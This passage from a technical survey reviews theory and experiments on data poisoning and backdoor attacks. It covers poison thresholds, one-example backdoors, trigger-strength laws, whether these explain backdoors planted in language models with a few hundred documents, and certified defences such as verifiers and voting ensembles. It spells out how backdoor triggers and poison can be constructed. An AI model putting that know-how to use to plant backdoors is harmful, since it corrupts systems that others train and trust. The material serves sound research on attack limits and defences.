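On the income task, the attack used at most 16 per cent more poison than the minimum. On the other tasks it sometimes used about twice the minimum, so a more efficient attack may exist. The minimum applies only to the model that the attack produced, and an attack that produced a different model might do the same damage with less poison. Suya and colleagues give no minimum for logistic regression, because they could not compute the largest loss gap exactly.

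### How much poison a chosen model requires

Lu and colleagues ask which weights an attacker can make training stop at, given a certain ratio ε of poisoned to clean examples. Training can stop only where the gradients cancel:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0,

where each g is an average over examples. For logistic regression with two classes, this condition leads to a simple threshold. Take the dot product of both sides with the target weights w. An example that w scores t in favour of its label then contributes

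−t / (1 + eᵗ).

This is never lower than −0.278, which it reaches at t = 1.28, but it has no upper limit. Clean examples that the target model gets wrong contribute positive amounts, and each poisoned example can cancel at most 0.278. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ (average contribution of the clean examples) / 0.278.

If the target model gives every clean example a score of −1, each one contributes 0.731, so the attacker needs at least 2.6 poisoned examples for every clean one. If the target weights are ten times smaller, the scores are −0.1 and the minimum falls to 0.19, although both models misclassify every clean example. But a poisoned example must then be ten times as long to get a score of 1.28. An attacker who can use more extreme poisoned examples therefore needs fewer of them.

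When inputs can be arbitrarily large, the threshold is exact for this learner, and suitable poison exists whenever ε is above it. Realistic limits on the inputs can only make the attack harder. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a single example with a large enough error can have an arbitrarily large effect on the weights.

For neural networks, the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues chose target ResNet-18 weights that lose 21.69 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and calculated a threshold of 1.29 for reaching them by poisoning. They used the two-class formula because it predicted their experiments better, but the minimum they prove for ten classes is about four times smaller.

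The limits in this work apply to whether an attack can reach a particular set of weights, not to how much damage it can do, although Lu describes the work as "quantifying the fundamental limits of data poisoning attacks". With ε at only 0.03, the attack on ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 13.73 points without reaching its target weights.

### Backdoors in learners that fit every example

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove guarantees for backdoor attacks without choosing a target model. Their attacker takes random examples from one of two classes, adds a trigger that leaves the true label unchanged, and labels them as the other class. The learner may pick any classifier that makes no errors on the combined clean and poisoned training set.

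Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists exactly when the learner's class of classifiers has a *memorisation capacity* of at least one for sets of triggered inputs. This capacity is the number of separate sets of inputs that a classifier in the class can label in any combination while still labelling practically all clean data correctly.

For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean image, a linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its output on clean images. The attacker can then use a bright corner pixel as the trigger. In general, if the clean data occupies s of the input's d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. In one of the paper's examples, the data fills an entire convex region and linear classifiers have zero capacity.

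The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

( V + log(1/δ) ) / η,

where η is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear. The learner fits all the poison, and a classifier that fits enough random triggered examples will also give the attacker's label to most new ones. Clean data cannot outvote the poison, because some classifier always fits both.

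The number of poisoned examples can still be very large. Linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized images have a VC dimension of 3,073. If the formula's unspecified constant is 1, then for η = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent it gives about 307,600 poisoned examples, about six times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

An attacker can sometimes find a trigger without knowing the data, because a random direction works if the input has enough dimensions beyond those the data occupies. But if the trigger is shorter than the *margin*, the distance between the clean examples and the boundary, enough poison makes it impossible to fit all the examples while keeping that margin. A learner that requires the margin can therefore detect that something is wrong with the data.

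Requiring zero training error is restrictive, and *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) allows some error. As Peinemann and colleagues describe the result, the error on triggered inputs is at most about r/ρ, where r is the average error on data like the poisoned training set and ρ is the poisoned fraction, because a higher error on the triggered part alone would push the average above r. With r = 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the limit is 2 per cent. With the same r and one poisoned example in 50,000, r/ρ is 50, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

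Wang, Xian and colleagues also show that if the clean data is normally distributed, the best trigger lies in the direction where the data varies least. If the data does not vary in some direction, a backdoor there succeeds as the amount of data goes to infinity. Their definition of success requires only that the error on triggered inputs stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's error, and Peinemann and colleagues point out that this constant could be very large.

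### Provable watermarks for poisoned data

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proves results about watermarking poisoned data rather than about the poisoning itself. In its setting, owners poison their own datasets to stop others from training on them, and add a watermark so that authorised users can recognise the poisoned images with a secret key.

The watermark changes q of an image's pixel values by a small amount e, up or down as the key dictates. A user with the key multiplies the pixel values by the key's numbers and adds up the results. The changes from the watermark all add up, giving q·e, while the rest of the image largely cancels. If the owner keeps the watermark and the poison on separate pixel values, and gives each image its own key, then

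q > (2/e²)·log(1/ω)

is enough for a marked image to score higher than an unmarked one with probability above 1 − 2ω. For changes of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 and ω = 5 per cent, q must be at least 1,522 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a watermark of suitable length weakens the poison only slightly. The proof assumes that any network with a low enough loss on the poisoned data also achieves the attacker's aim. Existing attacks are supposed to supply such poison, but the evidence for them is experimental. Guaranteeing that the poison works would mainly require proving that assumption.

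The experiments suggest that detection needs fewer watermarked values than the theorem requires. With 500 watermarked values, a marked image outscored an unmarked one about 99.7 per cent of the time, and a backdoor called Narcissus worked on 95.0 per cent of triggered images. With 1,500 values, close to the proved requirement, the backdoor's success fell to 80.6 per cent, and with 2,000 it fell to 22.5 per cent, because the watermark left too few pixels for the poison.

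### One poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker knows only:

- the number n of clean training examples and an upper limit R on the length of each one
- the learning algorithm, including the number C that sets how heavily it weighs errors against large weights
- the type of model and the range of its outputs, from −B to B.

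The learner picks the weights f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(f·xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1, and labels an input +1 if f·x is at least 0. The attacker picks a random direction, adds one example x_p of length r in that direction, and labels it +1. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds B·x_p to an input.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything. Let τ be a number such that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between x_p and every clean example is between −τ and τ. The theorem states that the backdoor then works on every clean input if

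r > ½·( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) ).

The proof is short. At the minimum the slope of the loss is zero, which gives

f = C·Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum covers the examples with yᵢ(f·xᵢ) below 1, and may partly include those at exactly 1. Suppose training has not learned the poison, so that f·x_p is below 1. Then x_p is in the sum with its full weight. Taking the dot product of both sides with x_p gives

f·x_p = C·( r² + Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_p) ) ≥ C·( r² − nτRr ),

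because each of the n clean examples can contribute at most τRr in the opposite direction. If r satisfies the theorem's condition, the right side is greater than 1. This contradicts the assumption that f·x_p is below 1, so training must have learned the poison.

The trigger then works because

f·(x + B·x_p) = f·x + B·(f·x_p) ≥ −B + B = 0.

The only randomness in this argument comes from the attacker's random direction. If that direction is suitable, the backdoor works on every clean input, and the seed does not matter because the learner's problem has only one solution.

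However, the proof covers only very large poisons. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and R = C = 1, the condition requires r to exceed 100.01, about 100 times the length of the longest clean example. The trigger is B times longer still. A τ of 0.1 is also realistic only in a high-dimensional space. It needs about 1,650 dimensions to hold for all 1,000 examples with 95 per cent probability.

The bound is large because the proof allows every clean example to pull against the poison at full strength. In practice, examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin exert no pull, and the pulls of the others partly cancel out. If the 1,000 examples pointed in unrelated directions, their combined pull would typically be about 0.8R instead of 100R.

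The attack worked in experiments with a much smaller poison than the theorem requires. Spambase is a collection of emails, each described by 57 numbers, with about 2,000 used for training. For 95 per cent confidence on this dataset, the theorem requires a poison about 1,000 times the maximum length of the clean data. Peinemann and colleagues found in their experiments that a poison within that maximum length was enough, as was a trigger of similar size.

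The condition on r is also much weaker if the clean data has no component in some direction and the attacker knows that direction. The products xᵢ·x_p are then zero, and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, or just over 1 in the example above. In this case, the poisoned classifier gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as an unpoisoned one. Peinemann and colleagues tested this by adding a coordinate that was zero in every clean example, and the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs were identical to two decimal places.

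For other directions, they prove that the error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the average error on poisoned data, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, that factor is 1.001. This guarantee describes a slightly different attack from the backdoor theorem, because it treats the training set as n random draws from a mixture in which one example in n is poisoned. Such a training set contains the poison only about 63 per cent of the time, whereas the backdoor theorem assumes that it is always present.

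A similar theorem covers linear regression, where the attacker wants the model to output a particular number. The poison's influence weakens as the prediction approaches that number, so the poison has to be longer. The attacker must also be able to query the trained model to set the trigger's strength.

### Extending the proof to neural networks

A ReLU network has no such formula for its trained weights, so Peinemann and colleagues follow its output on x_p during training. Under gradient flow on a squared loss, that output changes at the rate

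−Σ ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ )·K(x_p, xᵢ),

where the sum covers all training examples, including the poison itself. K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′, taken with respect to the weights. It measures how much training on one input changes the output on the other.

The poison's own term raises the output towards 1, and the clean examples may lower it. The proof that the poison's term outweighs theirs requires K(x_p, x_p) to be large compared with K(x_p, xᵢ). Both values depend on the lengths of the inputs' representations in each layer and on the angles between them.

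Each ReLU layer makes this harder, because it brings different inputs closer together. By the formula in the paper, two inputs at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide random layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The attacker makes up for this with a longer poison. If the poison is long enough, the network's output on x_p will with high probability eventually exceed a chosen value such as 0.9.

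The trigger relies on the network having no *biases*, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Without them, multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. Therefore

f(x + α·x_p) = α·f(x_p + x/α).

When α is large, x/α is tiny, so the network's output is close to its output on x_p, which is positive. To choose α, the attacker has to know how quickly the output can change near x_p.

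The theorem assumes that every layer starts with random weights and stays close to them. It therefore mainly covers the *lazy regime*, in which training barely changes the network's internal features. The layers must also be very wide. The required width grows with the fourth power of both 1/δ, where δ is the allowed error in each layer, and a measure of how spread out the inputs are. If δ is 0.1, that measure is 3, and the unspecified constant is 1, each layer needs about 810,000 units.

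The networks in the experiments had between 64 and 2,048 units in each hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues trained a network to tell vehicles from animals, adding one poisoned example to 50,000 clean ones. The backdoor worked on every triggered test image in all ten runs. The poison's length was at most that of the longest clean image, while the trigger was about four times that length. These results suggest that the attack works well outside the theorem's conditions, but they do not extend the proof, and ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

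The theorems do not cover detection. A poisoned example with 100 times the norm of any clean example would fail the simplest check, and no valid image file could store its pixel values.

### Trigger strength and the learning of features

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger must be when only a small share of the data is poisoned. Their clean data consists of two bell-curve clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts these examples by a trigger of strength α and gives them the other label. The model is

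f(x) = w·x + (β/2)·(u·x)² + c.

The squared term is the model's only nonlinear part, and it responds to inputs that lie far along the direction u. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of the model. In the first, β is zero, so the model is linear and represents the lazy regime. In the second, u points in the direction most sensitive to the trigger, which represents the *feature-learning regime*, where a network's internal features adapt to the data. The remaining weights minimise the squared loss on an unlimited amount of data.

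In a linear model, the poison tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger shifts a test input by α, so the total effect is proportional to πα². In the second model, the poison makes the size of β proportional to πα². A triggered input produces a squared term proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴.

For rare poison and a strong trigger, these effects lead to exact success rates. Let A be the trigger's strength relative to the noise in its direction, and let S be the distance from each cluster's centre to the midpoint between them, also relative to the noise. With Φ again the bell-curve probability, the success rates are

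linear: Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA²/(πA² + 2) )

feature learning: Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) ).

To keep the success rate constant as the poisoned fraction π shrinks, the attacker has to increase the trigger strength A in proportion to π^(−1/2) in the linear model but only π^(−1/4) with feature learning. For example, when S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93 per cent. If 1 per cent of the class is poisoned, a 90 per cent success rate then requires A to be about 25 in the linear model and 6 with feature learning. If 0.01 per cent is poisoned, it requires about 251 and 19. In both models, the success rate levels off at no more than 98.5 per cent as the trigger gets stronger, and clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

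Seddik and Seddik set u by hand to the attacker's best case instead of learning it. When they trained u as well, its alignment with the trigger was between 60 and 95 per cent of the maximum. By their formula, the attacker would then need a trigger up to about 1.7 times as strong, but the −1/4 law would still hold.

The experimental support for the two exponents comes from artificial data. Seddik and Seddik estimated the means and covariances of three image datasets and drew samples from normal distributions with those means and covariances. The exponents measured on these samples were close to −1/4 and −1/2. They also trained a neural network in both regimes, and at every poison fraction the attack needed a weaker trigger with feature learning. The network result supports the claim that feature learning helps the attacker, but it is weaker evidence for the exact exponents.

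### Which direction and strength are best?

The paper by Seddik and Seddik contradicts itself on where to put the trigger. Its formula for the trigger's relative strength is A = αT, with

T = √(v·Σ⁻¹v),

where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the noise. If the data has a standard deviation of s along v, and v is one of the data's principal directions, then T = 1/s. T is therefore largest where the data varies least. The accompanying text states the opposite, that a trigger is cheaper in a direction where the data varies a lot.

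The formula is consistent with the other theorems, which also favor triggers in directions where the clean data varies little. Wang, Xian and colleagues found the direction of least variance best for bell-curve data, and Flynn and colleagues proved the same for linear models with a squared loss. The one-poison attack is easiest in a direction that the clean data does not use. Seddik and Seddik's experiments put the trigger in the direction of greatest variance, where their own formula implies the attack is hardest.

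Results on trigger strength also seem to conflict. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker, but Flynn and colleagues found that success peaks at a finite strength and then falls. The difference is that Flynn and colleagues vary the trigger only in the training data and keep the test-time trigger fixed, since a sticker on a road sign, for example, can only be so large.

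For a squared loss, Flynn and colleagues show that the model's response to the trigger direction is approximately

h(α) = aα / (b + cα²),

where α is the strength in training and a, b and c do not depend on it. With all three equal to 1, the response is 0.5 at α = 1 but only 0.1 at α = 10. A fixed test trigger therefore has less effect after training with the stronger one.

If the test trigger has strength α too, its total effect is

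α·h(α) = aα² / (b + cα²).

This never decreases as α grows, rising from 0.5 at α = 1 to 0.99 at α = 10. It has the same form as the fraction πA²/(πA² + 2) in the linear model of Seddik and Seddik, so the two papers' results agree once the test trigger is treated the same way.

In a linear model, the −1/2 law holds even if the attacker chooses the training trigger separately. When poison is rare, a and c are roughly proportional to the poisoned fraction, while b does not depend on it. The highest possible response, a/(2√(bc)), is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of that fraction. With 100 times less poison, the attacker still needs a test trigger about ten times stronger for the same effect.

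### Do these theorems explain the results on language models?

If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the clean data grows 20-fold, π becomes about 20 times smaller, and under the −1/4 law the attacker needs a trigger 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger. This does not support Seddik and Seddik's description of their law as "the theoretical counterpart" of the finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes.

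The table shows what each theorem requires in this situation.

| Theorem | Change needed when clean data grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, learner fits every example | None |
| Wang, Xian and colleagues | Average error about 20 times lower for the same bound |
| Peinemann and colleagues, random direction | Poison at least 20 times longer |
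| Peinemann and colleagues, unused direction | None |
| Seddik and Seddik, linear | Trigger about 4.5 times stronger |
| Seddik and Seddik, feature learning | Trigger about 2.1 times stronger |

The mismatch is larger if the trigger stays the same, as it did in the main language-model experiments. With α fixed, the success rate in the model of Seddik and Seddik depends only on π, with or without feature learning, so the attacker has to poison a constant fraction of the data. The training text in those experiments grew by a factor of about 43, so the law predicts that the number of poisoned documents needed would grow by the same factor. The number actually needed grew by a factor of at most 2.5.

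The law could still fit if larger language models responded more strongly to the same trigger phrase. The trigger's effective strength would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 from the smallest model to the largest. Seddik and Seddik offer no evidence of such growth, and nothing in their model would produce it.

The two rows with no change fit the experiments better. In both theorems, the trigger can use a direction that clean data leaves free, much as a rare trigger phrase is absent from ordinary text. But neither theorem covers language models, which do not fit every training example and are far from linear. Manoj and Blum's bound would also be far too high to explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough in the experiments. The VC dimension of a large network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights, so the bound would require billions of poisoned examples for the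 model with 13 billion weights.

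## Exact computation and limits proved for all attacks

The theorems about poisoning cover whole classes of learners, but to do so, most of them assume conditions that real training does not meet. For one particular network or training run, a solver can sometimes calculate the worst outcome directly. The result applies only to that network or run, but it can establish whether any other permitted attack would do more damage, which experiments cannot.

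### Closing in from both sides

Suppose the best known attack on a model causes 12 errors on 100 test inputs, and a certificate proves that no permitted attack can cause more than 30. The worst case is then between 12 and 30 errors. It is at least 12 because someone has carried out the attack, and at most 30 because the proof covers every permitted attack, including those nobody has thought of.

Further computation can narrow the gap by finding a stronger attack, which raises the 12, or a tighter proof, which lowers the 30. Neither changes the other number. If the search finds an attack that causes 19 errors and a better proof lowers the certificate to 19, that attack is optimal. While a gap remains, it is unknown how much of it comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose proof.

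Upper limits usually come from a *relaxation*, which also allows attacks that no real attacker could make, because the larger problem is easier to solve. It still includes every real attack, so the real worst case cannot exceed the relaxed one.

As an invented example, take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The attacker wants a large output. A crude relaxation treats the two units separately and, since each can reach 1, gives an upper bound of 2 on the output, although no single x makes both units large. A better relaxation replaces each unit with a straight line that is never below it, (1 + x)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. The lines add up to 1 for every x, so the output is at most 1. The input x = 1 reaches that value, so it is a provably optimal attack.

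When a relaxation is too loose, a solver can use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into parts and computes an upper limit for each. With the crude relaxation, it considers x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. One unit is off in each half, so the upper limit falls from 2 to 1. In larger problems, the solver discards every part whose upper limit is no higher than the best attack found so far, and splits the remaining parts again. The number of parts can double with each unit, so the search can take exponential time, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

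A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove every true claim of the kind it handles. The crude relaxation alone is sound but incomplete, since it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5. Adding splitting makes it complete.

### Provably smallest adversarial examples

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a complete solver, to measure how far a good gradient attack falls short of the optimum. Reluplex either finds an input within a given distance that gets the attacker's label or proves that none exists. They started from the gradient attack's adversarial example and used binary search to find the smallest change that works. If the attack needed a change of 0.08, for instance, the solver would next check whether 0.04 is enough. Seven such checks narrow the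 range to less than 0.001, the precision they used.

The network was very small even for its time, with fewer than 100 hidden units, but it classified 97 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues took ten images and searched for changes that would make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, only 38 of the 90 searches finished.

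In those 38 cases, the gradient attack needed an average change of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the provable minimum averaged 0.038. The average improvement per case was about 12 per cent, but in many cases the minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below what the attack had found. Gaps of that size can distort experiments. If the smallest change an attack finds is 0.10 but 0.06 would be enough, a test with a limit of 0.08 wrongly counts the image as robust.

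Carlini and colleagues read the average as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks come close to the worst case. But they report that when the attack failed, gradient descent had stopped at a poor local minimum, and taking random steps before restarting it did not help much. A small step towards the true optimum did help, but an attacker cannot know that direction. The 52 unfinished searches may also have been the harder ones, so the 12 per cent figure may not hold for them.

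The same method gave a rare proof that a defence made a network harder to fool on average. In 35 cases, the search finished on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Across these cases, adversarial training raised the average minimum change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn this result for those cases, because each minimum is proved. However, adversarial training made the network easier to fool in seven of them.

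### What complete verifiers handle now

Programs that attempt such proofs are called *verifiers*, and their developers compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 entries and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof that no violation exists and 1,182 with a counterexample. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

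The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
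| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

This is a large advance on the network of 2017, but the number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty. The VGG-16 problems let the attacker change anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and the easiest leave very little freedom. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsettled. Training also affects difficulty. The CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with the same kind of bounds that the verifier uses, which makes proofs easier. But that problem set excluded images that simple bounds could settle, and allowed only 100 seconds for each problem.

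A larger test shows the gap between attack and certificate in practice. For one set of problems, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For a wide CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of at most 2 on the usual scale, the verifier proved 60.28 per cent of the images safe and ran out of time on 14.33 per cent, so the network's robust accuracy on the 10,000 images is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent. For a network of the same shape, trained and tested for changes of up to 8, the range is only 34.60 to 35.92 per cent.

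SuperSimple, an entry in the competition, runs projected gradient descent and, if that fails, computes bounds without splitting. It found 33 counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 networks, as many as the winner, and 35 on TinyImageNet, where the winner found 38. But on 60 problems that researchers had built to include counterexamples hidden from gradient attacks, it found none, while the winner found 45. Gradient attacks therefore seem to miss little on ordinary image classifiers, although the unsettled problems could contain counterexamples that neither program found.

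Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but a proof of safety depends on the verifier's code being correct. On the vision transformers, the program ACT reported all 200 problems safe, 77 more than the winner could settle. The designers of that set had already removed images that a strong gradient attack could break, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The judges penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, so its results on the vision transformers need confirmation. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs that other programs can check.

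### A whole training run in one program

In poisoning, a network's weights are unknowns that depend on the attacker's choices, whereas verifying a trained network treats them as known numbers. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) therefore write the data changes, every training step and the final test into a single *mixed-integer program*. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

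**The data.** Each training example i has a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not. The switches may add up to at most n, the poison budget. If the labels yᵢ are 0 or 1, the new label ỹᵢ must satisfy

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ.

When sᵢ is 0, both ends equal yᵢ and the label cannot change. When sᵢ is 1, the ends are 0 and 1, so the attacker can choose either label.

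The weights after each training step are separate unknowns, tied to the previous weights by the SGD update rule. The classifiers are trained with the *hinge loss*, which is zero for any example that the model classifies correctly by a margin of at least 1. Such an example does not affect the gradient. Another switch for each example in each step indicates whether the example affects the gradient.

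**The test.** A final set of switches records the predicted class of each test input, and the solver maximises the number of errors.

Any values that satisfy all these constraints form a working poisoning attack, and any upper bound the solver proves is a certificate. The method is sound and complete, and its formulas also cover ReLU networks.

The experiments, however, used only linear models. Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver one hour per problem. Their Halfmoons dataset has 100 training points in two interlocking crescents, with a fixed set of nine features computed from each point's coordinates. The solver proved an attack optimal only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For six or more, it still returned a valid certificate but could not prove that no stronger attack existed than the best one it had found.

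There are about 79 million ways to flip at most five of 100 labels, and about 1.3 billion ways to flip at most six. The model is so small that retraining it on every possibility is not absurd. Part of the solver does this, and can prove optimality for budgets of up to about four flips. Sosnin and colleagues call the framework a proof of concept, which seems right.

How hard a problem is depends on more than the budget. On 320 patient records used to predict the progress of diabetes, the solver found a provably optimal attack that changes 50 labels, each by up to 0.5. The attacker aimed to keep the training loss high, and the optimal poison made the loss oscillate instead of settling. So large a budget may have been manageable because this was a regression task with a squared loss, which needs none of the hinge-loss switches.

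In a third experiment, the attacker could replace eight of 80 flower measurements from the Iris dataset with arbitrary points, and training took only 16 steps. Tighter limits on the unknowns made the certificate improve faster but barely helped the solver find attacks. A local search found better attacks by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retraining many models at once. Adding this search substantially shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

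All these results hold for one fixed seed and one fixed order of the data, and each poisoned example keeps the place in the training order of the one it replaces. An attacker who does not know the seed has to use the same poison for every seed. Solving the problem separately for each seed still gives a limit, because

max over P of the average of J(θ(P, s)) ≤ the average over s of max over P of J(θ(P, s)).

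The left side is the most errors that a single poison can cause on average across seeds, while the right side allows a different poison for each seed. Suppose a poison can cause at most 10 errors under each of two seeds, but the best poison for either seed causes only 4 under the other. The right side is then 10, while either of those poisons averages 7. A proof that an attack is optimal for one seed therefore does not guarantee that it will work in somebody else's training run.

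### A limit that comes with an attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier with a convex loss. The attacker adds ε times as many examples as there are in the clean data, and every added example must get past the outlier filter.

Take any model θ′, whether or not training would ever produce it. The learner picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total is no higher than that of θ′. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher either. It is therefore at most

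(average loss of θ′ on clean data) + ε · (largest loss of θ′ on any permitted example).

For instance, if θ′ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 1.5 on anything that passes the filter, 3 per cent poison cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.095.

To find a good θ′, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to lower the limit. The examples it collects form an attack, so one run gives both an upper and a lower limit. The gap between the two limits shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows. This follows from the same online-learning argument that Suya and colleagues later used to steer a learner towards a chosen model.

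On two image tasks, telling ones from sevens and dogs from fish, the attack's training loss nearly reached the certified limit, which was below 0.1 even with 30 per cent poison. The gap was wider for test error. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried caused more than 4 per cent of test images to be misclassified on either task, while the certified limits were 7 and 10 per cent.

That defender had an unrealistic advantage, because its filter used the true centre of each class. A real defender must estimate the centres from data that may already be poisoned. With 30 per cent poison, the attack could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on ones and sevens from 1 to 40 per cent. With 5 per cent or less, the certificate still showed both datasets to be safe.

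Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even against the filter that used the true centres. The gap between the attack and the proved limit was also wide, partly because the relaxation allowed fractional word counts, which no real document could have.

The limits are approximate because they assume that training loss is close to test loss and that filtering the clean data hardly changes the model. They also require a convex loss. In a deep network, poison might lead training to a bad local minimum where the model's total loss is higher than that of θ′, and the first step of the argument would then fail.

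### Every set of weights that training could reach

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for convexity by calculating, after each training step, a region containing every set of weights that a permitted poison could have produced. If every model in the final region labels a test input correctly, no poison within the budget can cause the trained model to mislabel it. The method works on ordinary gradient-based training and is sound but incomplete.

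The incompleteness arises because the bounds get looser with each step. Suppose one weight θ is trained to approach a number x with the loss ½(θ − x)² and a step size of 0.1. Each step replaces θ with θ − 0.1(θ − x), which shrinks the range of possible values of θ to 0.9 times its width. But simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ as if they could have different values, so it calculates a range 1.1 times as wide. After 50 steps, the true range has shrunk to about 0.5 per cent of its original width, while the calculated range has grown 117-fold.

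On all the small problems in their 2026 mixed-integer paper, Sosnin and colleagues found that existing step-by-step methods could certify only that accuracy was at least 0 per cent, which is true of any model. They blame the small datasets, where each poisoned example has more influence. The mixed-integer program did better because it keeps all the steps in one problem instead of replacing the result of each with a box.

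### Votes among many models

A defender can train many deep networks and let them vote, which gives a certificate without any analysis of the training process. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that splits the training examples into separate parts without using their labels, then trains one classifier on each part. If the random seeds are fixed, flipping one label can change at most one vote.

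Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a picture, and 70 choose "plane", 20 choose "bird" and 10 choose other classes. "Plane" leads "bird" by 50 votes, and each vote that moves from "plane" to "bird" reduces that lead by two. If ties go to "plane", 25 flipped labels cannot change the result.

This certificate assumes the worst case, in which one flipped label is enough to change any classifier's vote. If changing each vote takes at least three flips, an attacker who must change 26 votes needs at least 78 flips, and the certificate rises from 25 to 77. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand, and prove that these numbers can be combined into the best certificate for the whole ensemble in polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers analysed this way withstood up to 26.5 per cent more flips, for the median test image, than 1,000 classifiers under the one-flip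 assumption.

Much of the earlier gap therefore came from a loose certificate, and a better proof closed part of it without any change to the attack. But the certificate covers only the vote, so it doesn't limit what the same poison would do to a single network trained on all the data.

### Networks of infinite width

The classifiers in that CIFAR-10 result were infinitely wide networks, for which a formula gives the outcome of training. The formula uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which is the K(x, x′) from Peinemann and colleagues' neural-network proof, averaged over random starting weights. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays fixed during training. It also does not depend on the labels, so flipping labels does not change it.

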